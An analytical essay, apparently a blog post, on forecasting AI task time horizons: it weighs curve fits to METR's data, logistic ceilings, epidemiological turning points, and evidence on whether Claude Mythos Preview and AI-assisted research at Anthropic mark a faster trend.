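Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, as the one in the *AI 2027* forecast does. The posterior for that date barely differed from the prior, because METR's results were about equally probable under every date in the range Moss had considered plausible beforehand. A date estimated by fitting such a curve to these data therefore mostly reflects what the forecaster assumed.

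A METR researcher replied that METR's data goes back to 2019 and that most of the rival curves would probably fit the early years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range best. The objection is reasonable, because a forecaster needs a longer span of data to measure a bend. Moss then refitted the curves to all the models. The scores moved closer together, to within about three points, and the older models added a kink that no single smooth curve followed well.

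A long span of data helps only if one curve describes all of it. If the trend changed speed around 2024, we can't use the models from 2019 to 2023 to tell which of Moss's curves the current trend follows.

Moss argued that the 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Hard tasks pull down a model's average success rate more than easy ones raise it, so a horizon based on tasks of typical difficulty is longer than one based on a random task of the same length. METR's staff answered that their method is closer to the random-task definition, and Moss agreed that it had been a mistake to describe it as the typical-difficulty one. The length of the 80% horizons remained in dispute, but the choice of definition affects the forecast less than the shape of the trend does. On the straight line, switching definitions moves the 125-year date by 20 months, from December 2032 to August 2034. Keeping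 the typical-difficulty definition and switching from the straight line to the quadratic moves it by almost three years.

### A fitted ceiling and the models that passed it

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani used METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) and got a very different answer from METR's. Besides a model with separate base and reasoning components, they fitted a single logistic curve to 15 leading AI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth measured in hours stops accelerating and starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had said that a logistic fit put this point far in the future.

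Much of the difference comes from the scale used for fitting. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas this logistic curve minimises errors in the horizon itself. Suppose a curve predicts 8 minutes for an early model with a measured horizon of 2 minutes, and 151 minutes for GPT-5, which measured 137 on METR's original tasks. The first prediction is wrong by a factor of four and the second by 10%. In minutes, the squared errors are 36 and 196, so the second counts about five times as much as the first, but on the log scale the first counts about 200 times as much as the second.

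A fit to raw horizons therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and it can miss the early ones by huge factors while adding little to the total error. It also gives the most weight to the noisiest measurements. METR's errors are roughly constant in doublings, so in minutes they grow with the horizon, and GPT-5's interval is wider than the entire horizon of any earlier model. The log scale suits these data better.

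The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the errors were measured in raw units, which METR's exponential was never meant to fit, and the logistic curve had an extra adjustable parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say the comparison isn't fair.

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the inflection date implies a ceiling. According to the scores tdo posted, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 92 minutes on METR's original tasks, and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) had one of 110 minutes. A curve running close to both would have been at about 103 minutes on the inflection date, 6 June, which puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

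METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 when the paper appeared, but the paper's fit ended with the model before it. That result alone was too noisy to rule out a ceiling of 206 minutes. GPT-5.2 then scored around six hours and Claude Opus 4.6 scored around 12, with a 95% interval that starts at 5.3 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence. These later scores come from METR's revised tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at 5.3 hours, the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. Barry's corrections would lower Opus 4.6's estimate to about 7.5 hours.

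No single model's result is as strong evidence against the ceiling as "12 hours against 3.4" suggests. But the results together show that this particular curve is wrong. If the horizon had been levelling off since mid-2025, new models should have clustered just below the ceiling. Instead they kept passing it by wider margins, and by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached the limit of METR's tasks.

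The two-component model is harder to judge because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026. It places the inflection point of the reasoning component on 6 June. On METR's original long-run line, the horizon would have been only about four hours by early July, so both forecasts were too low. The remaining question is whether progress plateaued after July. According to Newsroom America, METR's update of 20 November 2026 found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This counts against an early plateau, although four or five months is a short time in which to see one.

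A logistic curve with a much higher ceiling is still possible. On any such curve, the speed in doublings equals the original speed multiplied by (1 − horizon / ceiling). When the horizon is a tenth of the ceiling, growth still runs at 90% of full speed, and a year or two of results couldn't distinguish that from 100%. But the ceiling is then only 3.3 doublings away. At four months per doubling, a trend that shows no visible slowdown could be well into its plateau less than two years later.

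Ge and colleagues said they aimed "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". They did not claim to have a reliable forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their curve matched past data closely but went wrong almost at once. This supports their point about fragility, but not their suggestion that a plateau was near.

They also suggest why growth can look exponential for years and then stop. In their model, the abilities contributed by different technologies multiply. Each technology follows its own S-shaped curve, and they prove that the product keeps rising steeply while new technologies take over from old ones, then flattens after the last. On this account, drawing a straight line on METR's chart means forecasting that breakthroughs as large as reasoning training will keep arriving on time. As they say, judging that forecast takes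 knowledge of the field, and another fit to the same 15 models won't settle the question.

### How epidemiologists fare with turning points

Epidemiologists have far more practice at predicting when exponential growth will end. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a standard epidemic model, with an added group of people in confinement, to daily cases from Spain's first wave of COVID-19. The data ran up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the national lockdown. Although the curve of infections had already begun to bend, the 95% range of forecasts ran from an epidemic that flattened out to one that kept growing exponentially at a slower rate. The model gave only a 26% chance that the measures in force would bring about a peak.

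The peak came around 18 April. This shows how little could be concluded from the earlier bend in the curve, but it doesn't show that the forecast was bad, since outcomes with a 26% chance happen about a quarter of the time, and Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March. In the paper's model, every lockdown bends the curve in the same way at first. Infections then fall if the lockdown is strict enough, and otherwise growth settles into a second, slower exponential.

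Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free artificial data, and the possible futures still diverged rapidly. Small differences in the model's parameters barely affected the fit to the past but grew exponentially in the forecast. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range either.

They also warn against fitting a logistic curve to an epidemic before its peak. A logistic curve has to level off, so the fit will produce a ceiling whatever the data look like, and it can't represent an epidemic that slows down without stopping. The same is true of a logistic curve fitted to time horizons. They used logarithms to fit their own model because raw numbers would have given too much weight to the latest days.

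Other outbreaks suggest that turning points become clear shortly after they happen. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, identified three turning points with a delay of 5 to 10 days. One marked the start of a second wave, which a forecaster would have missed by assuming that the first wave's plateau would last. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final number of cases became stable only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

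*Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* describes a forecast, finished on 10 April 2022, that correctly placed the turning point on 13 April. The forecast was made three days ahead, which is consistent with Castro and colleagues' claim that reliable forecasts are possible over short periods.

AI forecasters are worse off than epidemiologists. Health authorities count cases every day, while only a few frontier models come out each year. If it took five to ten new observations to recognise a turning point, as in Toronto, the delay at six models a year would be 10 to 20 months. Epidemiologists also know that an epidemic must end, because it runs out of people to infect, and roughly how many people there are. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on the length of task an AI can complete.

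### The argument from an infinite horizon

Since the data points can't determine the trend's shape, forecasters also argue from what they think AI will eventually be able to do. The AI Futures Project reasons that if an AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, its time horizon on that day will be infinite. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so the trend must become superexponential before then.

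A physicist who commented on the forecast objected to the first step, arguing that an AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. If a software engineer works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time writing software, a horizon of ten years already exceeds anything one person could do. Chess programs have long been far better than people, and their ratings are still finite and rising. On this view, the horizon could pass 10, 100 and 1,000 years on an ordinary exponential. The physicist added that any finite machine must have some limit.

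Another reader replied by comparing people with field mice. People can do things in an afternoon that a mouse could never do, so measured against mice, people have an infinite horizon. An AI might likewise do things that people never could. The comparison shows that an infinite horizon is a coherent idea and doesn't require infinite ability. It doesn't show whether the trend will reach one through a long acceleration or a late jump.

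Kokotajlo's reply was a simple model of how the horizon might reach infinity. An AI starts a task with a head start over a person, because it works fast and knows a great deal, but it gains less from each further hour. The person eventually catches up, and the time this takes is the AI's horizon:

horizon = head start / (person's gain per hour − AI's gain per hour)

Suppose the AI starts 8 points ahead and the person gains 1 point an hour more than the AI. The person catches up after 8 hours, so the horizon is 8 hours. If the difference in gains shrinks to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in successive years, the horizon rises to 10.7, 16 and 32 hours, then becomes infinite in the fourth year, when the difference reaches zero. But if the difference halves every year, the horizon goes from 8 to 16, 32 and 64 hours and keeps doubling every year. The model produces superexponential growth only if the AI matches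 the person's rate of gain by some definite date, and whether it will is disputed.

The physicist also doubted that performance rises in a straight line with time, because AI models usually gain less and less from extra computing effort and eventually nothing. Kokotajlo agreed that the lines should curve but said that curved versions gave the same qualitative result. He also said that it was reasonable to keep the exponential trend and lower the horizon required for an automated coder, and that the group's model allows for this.

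Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish when growth will speed up. The horizon could grow at a constant rate until 2035 and then rise sharply in the final months. That would be consistent with the argument, but a forecaster who had drawn a gradually steepening curve from 2025 onwards would have been years too early.

The word "every" also matters, because METR's chart covers tasks with answers that a program can check. In its November 2026 update, METR added work that depends more on judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI could therefore reach a very long horizon on the chart and still fail at work that many people do well.

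### Whether longer tasks add less difficulty

Lifland and Jurkovic also argue that each doubling in task length adds less difficulty than the one before. If they are right, steady gains in ability would already be producing an accelerating horizon.

METR's task data allow a partial check of this argument. If it is right, the curve Nguyen and Fithian fitted to convert human time into difficulty should rise more and more gently as tasks get longer. Instead, the curve flattens between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs again at roughly its earlier rate. Moss also found little curvature using a different method. So there is no sign of the effect on tasks of up to about a day. But the argument was mainly about projects of weeks and months, and METR's 2026 set has nothing that long.

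If the effect appears on longer tasks, METR's trend line could bend upwards even if the underlying ability kept growing at the same pace. Whether that brings automated research closer depends on how much ability automated research requires.

### Whether inputs will run short

The main argument for a slowdown is that progress has depended on rapid growth in computing power, data and research staff, and that this growth can't continue. Companies can multiply their spending on computing power several times, but each increase costs more than all the earlier ones combined. The AI Futures Project allows for such a slowdown, which is one reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

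The usual answer is that AI will start to do the research itself. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain.

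METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the gains. METR also noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

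The estimate also depends on models the public has not seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that recent internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. He says that with public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace, though he doubts it.

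The figure of 1.9 compares the average speeds of two periods. A trend that sped up once in October 2025 and has been steady since would give that figure, and so would one that has been accelerating every month. The argument for continued acceleration is that if AI use caused most of the speed-up, better models should speed up research further, unless each new improvement becomes harder to find at least as quickly as research effort grows. METR's investigation lends some support to the claim that AI use caused most of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of such bottlenecks.

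## Telling an outlier, a single jump and a faster trend apart

A model that scores well above the trend line may be an outlier, either because the test overstated its ability or because it was unusually good for its date. It may also mark a single jump, after which progress continues at the old speed from a higher level, or it may be the first visible point on a faster trend. All three would produce a high score for that one model, so a forecaster needs results from later models to tell them apart.

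Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, is the clearest recent case. On AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it scored about 5.8 points above the line Anthropic had fitted to its earlier models. Those models had gained 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead of that trend. The table shows how far above the old line later models of the same class should score. The last row assumes the new trend is twice as fast as the old one.

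| Explanation | Mythos Preview | Three months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Single jump | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Faster trend | 5.8 | 9.2 | 12.6 |

One follow-up model is often enough to show that a result was an outlier, but telling a single jump from a faster trend takes longer. Suppose each score, including Mythos's, has an error of 2 points from measurement noise and scatter combined. The height of the jump is then uncertain too. If a model released three months later scored exactly on the faster trend line, that score would be only twice as probable under the faster trend as under a single jump. At six months, it would be 18 times as probable, or less than 4 times if the error were 3 points.

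After seeing Mythos, a reader might give 40% to an outlier, 35% to a single jump and 25% to a faster trend. If the later models land on the faster line and the error is 2 points, her probability of a faster trend rises from 25% to about 60% after three months and 93% after six.

The follow-up models have to be comparable, though. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released within weeks of Mythos, scored only about a point above the old trend line, as a follow-up would if Mythos were an outlier. But Opus 4.7 belonged to a cheaper class of model, so its score showed that Opus models were still on that trend and revealed little about the next Mythos.

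A chart that shows only record scores makes an outlier harder to spot. If Mythos had been an outlier, it would have held Anthropic's record for about five months, until scores on the old trend line caught up, and the chart would have shown a flat stretch but no fall. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out when it calculated the trend's speed because the model did not set a record. Counting only record-setting models is a normal way to track the frontier, but it excludes the models most likely to reveal an outlier.

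### Why a technology need not return to its old line

After a high score, it is reasonable to expect a return to the trend if the model was lucky on the test. But if its developers found a better way to train models, they will use it again, and there is no reason to expect the next model to lose the gain.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. They applied the idea to historical data on 53 technologies, working with the logarithm of cost. In its simplest form:

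next value = present value + drift + shock

In a random walk with drift, the drift is the average change per period, and the shock is the random part of each period's change. Each period starts from where the last one ended, so a shock shifts the whole future path. If a model is 5.8 points above the old line, a forecaster who assumes a fixed line expects later models to return to it on average. One who assumes a random walk expects them to stay 5.8 points above it on average, which is the same forecast as for a single jump.

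A random walk also makes distant forecasts less certain, because future shocks accumulate. If σ is the standard deviation of one shock, and the forecaster estimates the drift from m past periods, the error τ periods ahead has this variance:

forecast variance = σ² × (τ + τ² / m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. With ten past periods, the standard deviation is about 1.05σ one period ahead and 4.5σ ten periods ahead. (The version that Farmer and Lafond used for their main results also lets neighbouring shocks be correlated.)

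Suppose three successive models land 6, 6.5 and 5.5 points above the old trend line. If scores scatter around a fixed line with an error of 2 points, each result looks like a separate surprise of about three standard deviations. If scores instead follow a random walk, where each model's gain carries over to the next, the first model gained 6 points more than usual, the second gained half a point more, and the third gained one point less, so only the first result is surprising. A forecaster checking whether the trend has sped up should therefore study the gains from each model to the next, because a single lasting gain keeps every later model above the old line.

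Test scores for AI models contain both kinds of error. The effect of luck with the tasks disappears with the next model, while the effect of a better training method persists. If the two effects are equally large on average, the formula for combining estimates gives each half the weight, so the best forecast keeps 2.9 of the 5.8 points.

### How Epoch AI tested for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published nine days after the release of Mythos, examined whether progress had sped up since 2023. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indexes that Epoch built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure.

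| Curve | What it assumes about speed |
|---|---|
| One straight line | It never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models have one level and speed, other models have another |
| Line with at most one breakpoint | It changes once, or not at all |
| Line with a logarithmic term | It rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | It rises as a power of time |
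| Exponential | It rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | It becomes infinite on a definite date |

To guard against overfitting, Epoch scored the curves on data they had not yet seen:

1. It fitted each curve to the earliest data only. For METR's horizons this first window ended in January 2024, and for the ECI in June 2024.
2. It used the fitted curves to predict all the later scores.
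3. It added the next observation to the window, refitted every curve and predicted again, until it ran out of data.
4. It averaged the errors at several distances into the future. Before comparing the curves, it had chosen six months as the distance that would count most.

Predicting each new score from earlier ones is a stricter test than fitting a line to all the scores at once. In an invented example, six quarterly scores are 100, 104, 108, 112, 120 and 128. A straight line fits all six fairly well. But a line fitted to the first four predicts 116 and 120 for the last two, which is too low by 4 and 8 points. Adding the fifth score raises the prediction for the sixth to 123, which is still too low by 5. A curve that steepened over time would predict these scores better.

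Epoch then checked whether the winner depended on a few observations by removing one model at a time and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined the set of best performers. Epoch calls this an approximate technique and not a formal statistical test.

It also repeated the exercise with four versions of each dataset. One contained only record-setting models, and another contained only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two recorded the best score available on each day, and one of them filled the gaps between records with a sloping line. This guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

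Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, namely the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. On each of these, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved roughly two to three times as fast, so the change in 2024 combined a jump with a faster trend.

A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

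The test is weaker evidence of how fast progress now is. On each measure, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Dividing the models into reasoning and other models also builds in some hindsight, as choosing a breakpoint after the fact does. Companies began using more computing power to answer questions and more reinforcement learning in the same few months, so the two lines can't be used to separate their effects. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

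Anyone reading the Mythos results in April had reason to take a faster trend seriously from the start, because Epoch had found that a similar speedup happened less than two years earlier.

### Four explanations for Mythos

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered the evidence before METR had measured Mythos. On Anthropic's index, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two months. Todd gave four possible explanations.

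The first explanation was a fluke, perhaps combined with Anthropic catching up after lagging on the ECI. The second was an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. Anthropic couldn't repeat such an increase every few months, so if this explanation is right, we should expect a jump, possibly followed by slower progress.

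Under the other two explanations, the gap would keep widening. One is that AI might be learning general planning and error-correction skills that carry over to tasks of any length. A commenter objected that a junior programmer who becomes good at tasks lasting weeks isn't automatically as good as a senior one at planning projects lasting years. The other explanation is that AI might already be speeding up the research that produces better AI.

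Todd thought a fluke and extra computing power were the most plausible explanations, largely because he calculated that AI-assisted research would speed up progress too little to explain Mythos, which seemed to have arrived at three times the normal pace. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought 1.6 times was more realistic. Since research also needs computing power, which AI assistance doesn't supply, Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold gain in labour would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. Anthropic itself estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace of overall progress.

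One score could establish little about how much the trend had sped up. Anthropic's own estimates used the same Mythos score but differed widely depending on when the trend was assumed to have changed. If it changed at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changed one model later, at Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

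Todd listed things to watch over the next three months: METR's 80% time horizon for Mythos, the ECI scores of the next one or two big releases, Anthropic's revenue, better estimates of how much AI helps researchers, and the price of computing power, which had risen 30% in four months after years of falling. He expected Mythos to have a time horizon of around 40 hours at 50% reliability and 6 hours at 80%, because METR's results had tended to follow Anthropic's index.

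Of these indicators, only the later releases could directly distinguish a single jump from a faster trend on the benchmarks. A better measurement of Mythos would show more accurately how high it scored, but not whether its successors would rise further above the old trend line.

In May, METR published a 50% horizon for Mythos of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, a trend starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would reach about 19 hours two months later. Both that value and Todd's figure of 40 hours lie within the interval, so the measurement could not show whether Mythos was ahead of the trend.

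Mythos's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. Todd put Opus 4.6's at about an hour, which would have grown to about 1 hour 37 minutes if it doubled every 89 days. Mythos was almost one doubling above that trend and almost one doubling below Todd's expectation. If the noise in comparing two models is about 0.7 doublings, as it was for 50% horizons in the middle of METR's range, neither gap is large enough to settle much. Readers could call the result high or disappointing, depending on whether they had expected the trend to continue or something spectacular.

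### What the unreleased models added

By the autumn, Anthropic had trained several more models, some of which the public had not seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used them in estimating that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

A single jump can produce much of an increase in the fitted speed. If models come out evenly over a year and a jump of J points happens halfway through, a straight line fitted to that year is too steep by 1.5 × J points a year. For Mythos's 5.8-point jump, the excess is 8.7 points a year. If the true speed stayed at 15.5 points a year throughout, the fitted speed would be 24.2, or 1.56 times the true speed. If the new line has to begin where the old one ended, the ratio is about 1.4. An increase of that size is therefore not enough to conclude that the true speed has changed.

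A single jump affects the fitted speed less as later models arrive, because those models improve at the old rate, while a real change of speed keeps raising it. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which is some evidence of a faster trend rather than a single jump.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists these as Model 2 (finished training in July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). They gave METR later data points than outsiders had, and the latest points are the most useful for telling a jump from a change in the trend's speed.

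The unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, but they are compatible with a jump followed by a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several lines and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fit the points well. The ratio was 1.69 when the faster trend started ten weeks after the first version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from it. With an old trend of 15.5 points a year, a jump alone implies a gain of 15.5 points over the next year, this combination implies about 25, and METR's ratio implies about 29.

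Fitted separately, the smaller Opus models were improving by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos class at 27 to 29 points a year. These rates can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may be using Mythos to train Opus, which would let Opus catch up for a while and then slow down. He also warns that the error bars are very large and the pattern could be noise.

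METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on how it analyses the benchmarks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Since an estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, the 95% interval around 1.9 understates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of method.

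### How to weigh evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR based its judgement on more than the public chart. In an eleven-week investigation, its staff held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training, computing power and research efficiency. They wrote a report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic heavily redacted. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

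Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and help others go faster.

An outside reader can still treat METR's conclusion as testimony. Suppose METR would have reached it 15% of the time if there had been only a jump, and 60% of the time if the trend really was faster. The Bayes factor is then 4 in favor of the faster trend, so the earlier reader, who gave 35% to a jump and 25% to a faster trend, would now think the faster trend about three times as likely as the jump. She should not update again on the points on the AECI chart, because METR had already used them.

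There are reasons to trust the testimony. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of the models. By Zvi's account, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have found only what they were looking for. But McCandlish said that Anthropic had set up the project expecting progress to keep accelerating. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. When a company chooses the timing of an assessment, the assessment is more likely to catch a fast period than a slow one.

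Even people with access to the internal evidence found some of it weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR gave these estimates very little weight because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

### Why the public index did not bend

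The public ECI shows no comparable change in the overall frontier. In Epoch's figures up to 1 September 2026, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, which is close to the post-2024 rate and far from double it.

Readers noticed a similar contrast in April, when an outside estimate put Mythos on trend on the ECI although it was well ahead of trend on AECI. Todd suggested this was because Anthropic's index contained more programming tasks. But a commenter pointed out that the outside estimate was Anthropic's AECI scores converted to the ECI scale. The two charts therefore used the same evidence about Mythos and compared it with different models. Anthropic's earlier models had been behind the frontier, so a model could be far ahead of Anthropic's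 trend and still be on the industry's trend.

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist extends this argument to the whole trend. The frontier's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster and took the lead. Anthropic's models had a speedup of about the same size, but not until late 2025. Plotting Anthropic's models separately on the public ECI shows this later speedup without using AECI or unreleased models.

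One company can start improving twice as fast without immediately speeding up the frontier, the best score at any company. For example, one company's best model might score 150 and improve by 14 points a year, while a rival at 145 speeds up from 14 points a year to 28. For the next four months the first company still holds the record, so the frontier keeps rising at 14 points a year. It speeds up only once the rival takes the lead. Industry revenue can mislead in the opposite direction. Todd noted that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth rate changes.

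nostalgebraist asks why anyone should explain Anthropic's break by AI-assisted research when nobody explained OpenAI's that way. Perhaps large-scale training of reasoning models simply reached Anthropic later. This fits METR's view that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's view of October 2026, when it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The two accounts can both be partly right if a late change in training started the faster trend and AI assistance then sustained it.

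If Anthropic only caught up with a change that OpenAI had already made, its rate of progress should now hold steady or drop back. If AI assistance is driving the acceleration, Anthropic's rate of progress should keep rising, and other companies that use AI heavily in research should show a second acceleration of their own. The public index had shown no such acceleration by September. However, like AECI, it covers well-specified tasks, and Naam disputes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* how much such tasks reveal about real research work.

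### What early readers of Mythos could have known

In April 2026 an outsider could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's Mythos was well ahead of the company's own trend, but could not tell from its score whether the next models would be further ahead. A single jump and a faster trend predicted the same score for Mythos, so the Bayes factor was 1 and any preference between them had to come from other evidence.

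Anthropic's April ratio of 1.86 almost matches METR's November ratio of 1.9, which makes the April estimate look better founded than it was. The April estimate depended on placing the break at Opus 4.5. Placing it at Opus 4.6 would have implied, from the same Mythos score, that the rate of progress had more than quadrupled, so a reader who accepted 1.86 because of that score alone was lucky that METR's later figure agreed.

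Todd's cautious reasoning holds up well, but the two explanations he favoured now look incomplete. Given METR's finding on training compute, a one-off increase in compute is a poor explanation for the whole year's progress, though it may still explain some of Mythos's lead. His estimate of AI's contribution also looks low for October. If the total speed-up is 1.9 times and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone adds about 70% to the old speed, compared with 20% in his calculation. But the models that Anthropic's researchers used had improved in the meantime, and he had said in advance which later releases would change his mind.

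Ajeya Cotra revised her forecast even earlier, before Mythos, when Opus 4.6 scored a time horizon of about 12 hours against her median guess of 24 for the end of the year. According to Planned Obsolescence, she did not take the 12 hours literally. She did not need a faster trend to justify a revision, because her forecast was for the horizon at a fixed date, not its growth rate. At 1.8 doublings a year, close to the rate she gave for 2019 to 2025, a true horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 37 by the end of December. If Barry's corrections are right and the true horizon was about 7.5 hours, it would reach only 23. Raising her forecast somewhat was therefore sound, but how far to raise it depended on the measurement noise.

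Other people changed their minds only in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that they should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that their research was speeding up. Those statements were weak evidence, since a company that sells AI might well make them whether or not its research had accelerated. Outsiders also didn't get the full picture from Anthropic's public risk report of August, which METR found "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

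By the summer, the Mythos score, the precedent of 2024 and the growing use of AI in research together were good grounds for giving a faster trend a substantial probability. Being nearly certain would have required knowledge of models that only insiders had seen. Mowshowitz asks people who changed their minds late whether they are really so sensitive to the exact points on the AECI chart. They should be when deciding between a single jump and a faster trend, because the models after Mythos were the first whose scores could distinguish the two.

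## Working out what a changed trend does to the forecast

Someone who decides that time horizons now double every four months, and not every seven, still has to work out what that does to a date. A forecast date has five parts: the present level, the speed, the shape of the curve, the level AI has to reach, and the link between benchmark tasks and real work. If growth is steadily exponential, they combine like this:

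months to go = doubling time × log₂(required horizon × gap / present horizon)

The gap is how many times longer a model's horizon is on the benchmark than on real work. A gap of 1 means the two horizons are equal.

If the present level is Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, the required level is one working month (167 hours), and the gap is 1, the horizon has to double 3.8 times. At seven months per doubling, that takes 27 months, until May 2028. At four months per doubling, with everything else unchanged, it takes 15 months, until May 2027.

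One model's score rarely changes the speed that much. In the earlier GPT-5 calculation, the first forecaster's doubling time fell from 7 months to 6.1, which would bring this date forward by about three months.

The required level often matters more. The table gives the months to go from 12 hours.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Steady, 7 months each | Steady, 4 months each | First doubling 4 months, each 10% shorter |
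|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 27 | 15 | 13 |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 52 | 30 | 22 |
| 3 working years (6,000 hours) | 9.0 | 63 | 36 | 24 |
| 125 working years (250,000 hours) | 14.3 | 100 | 57 | 31 |

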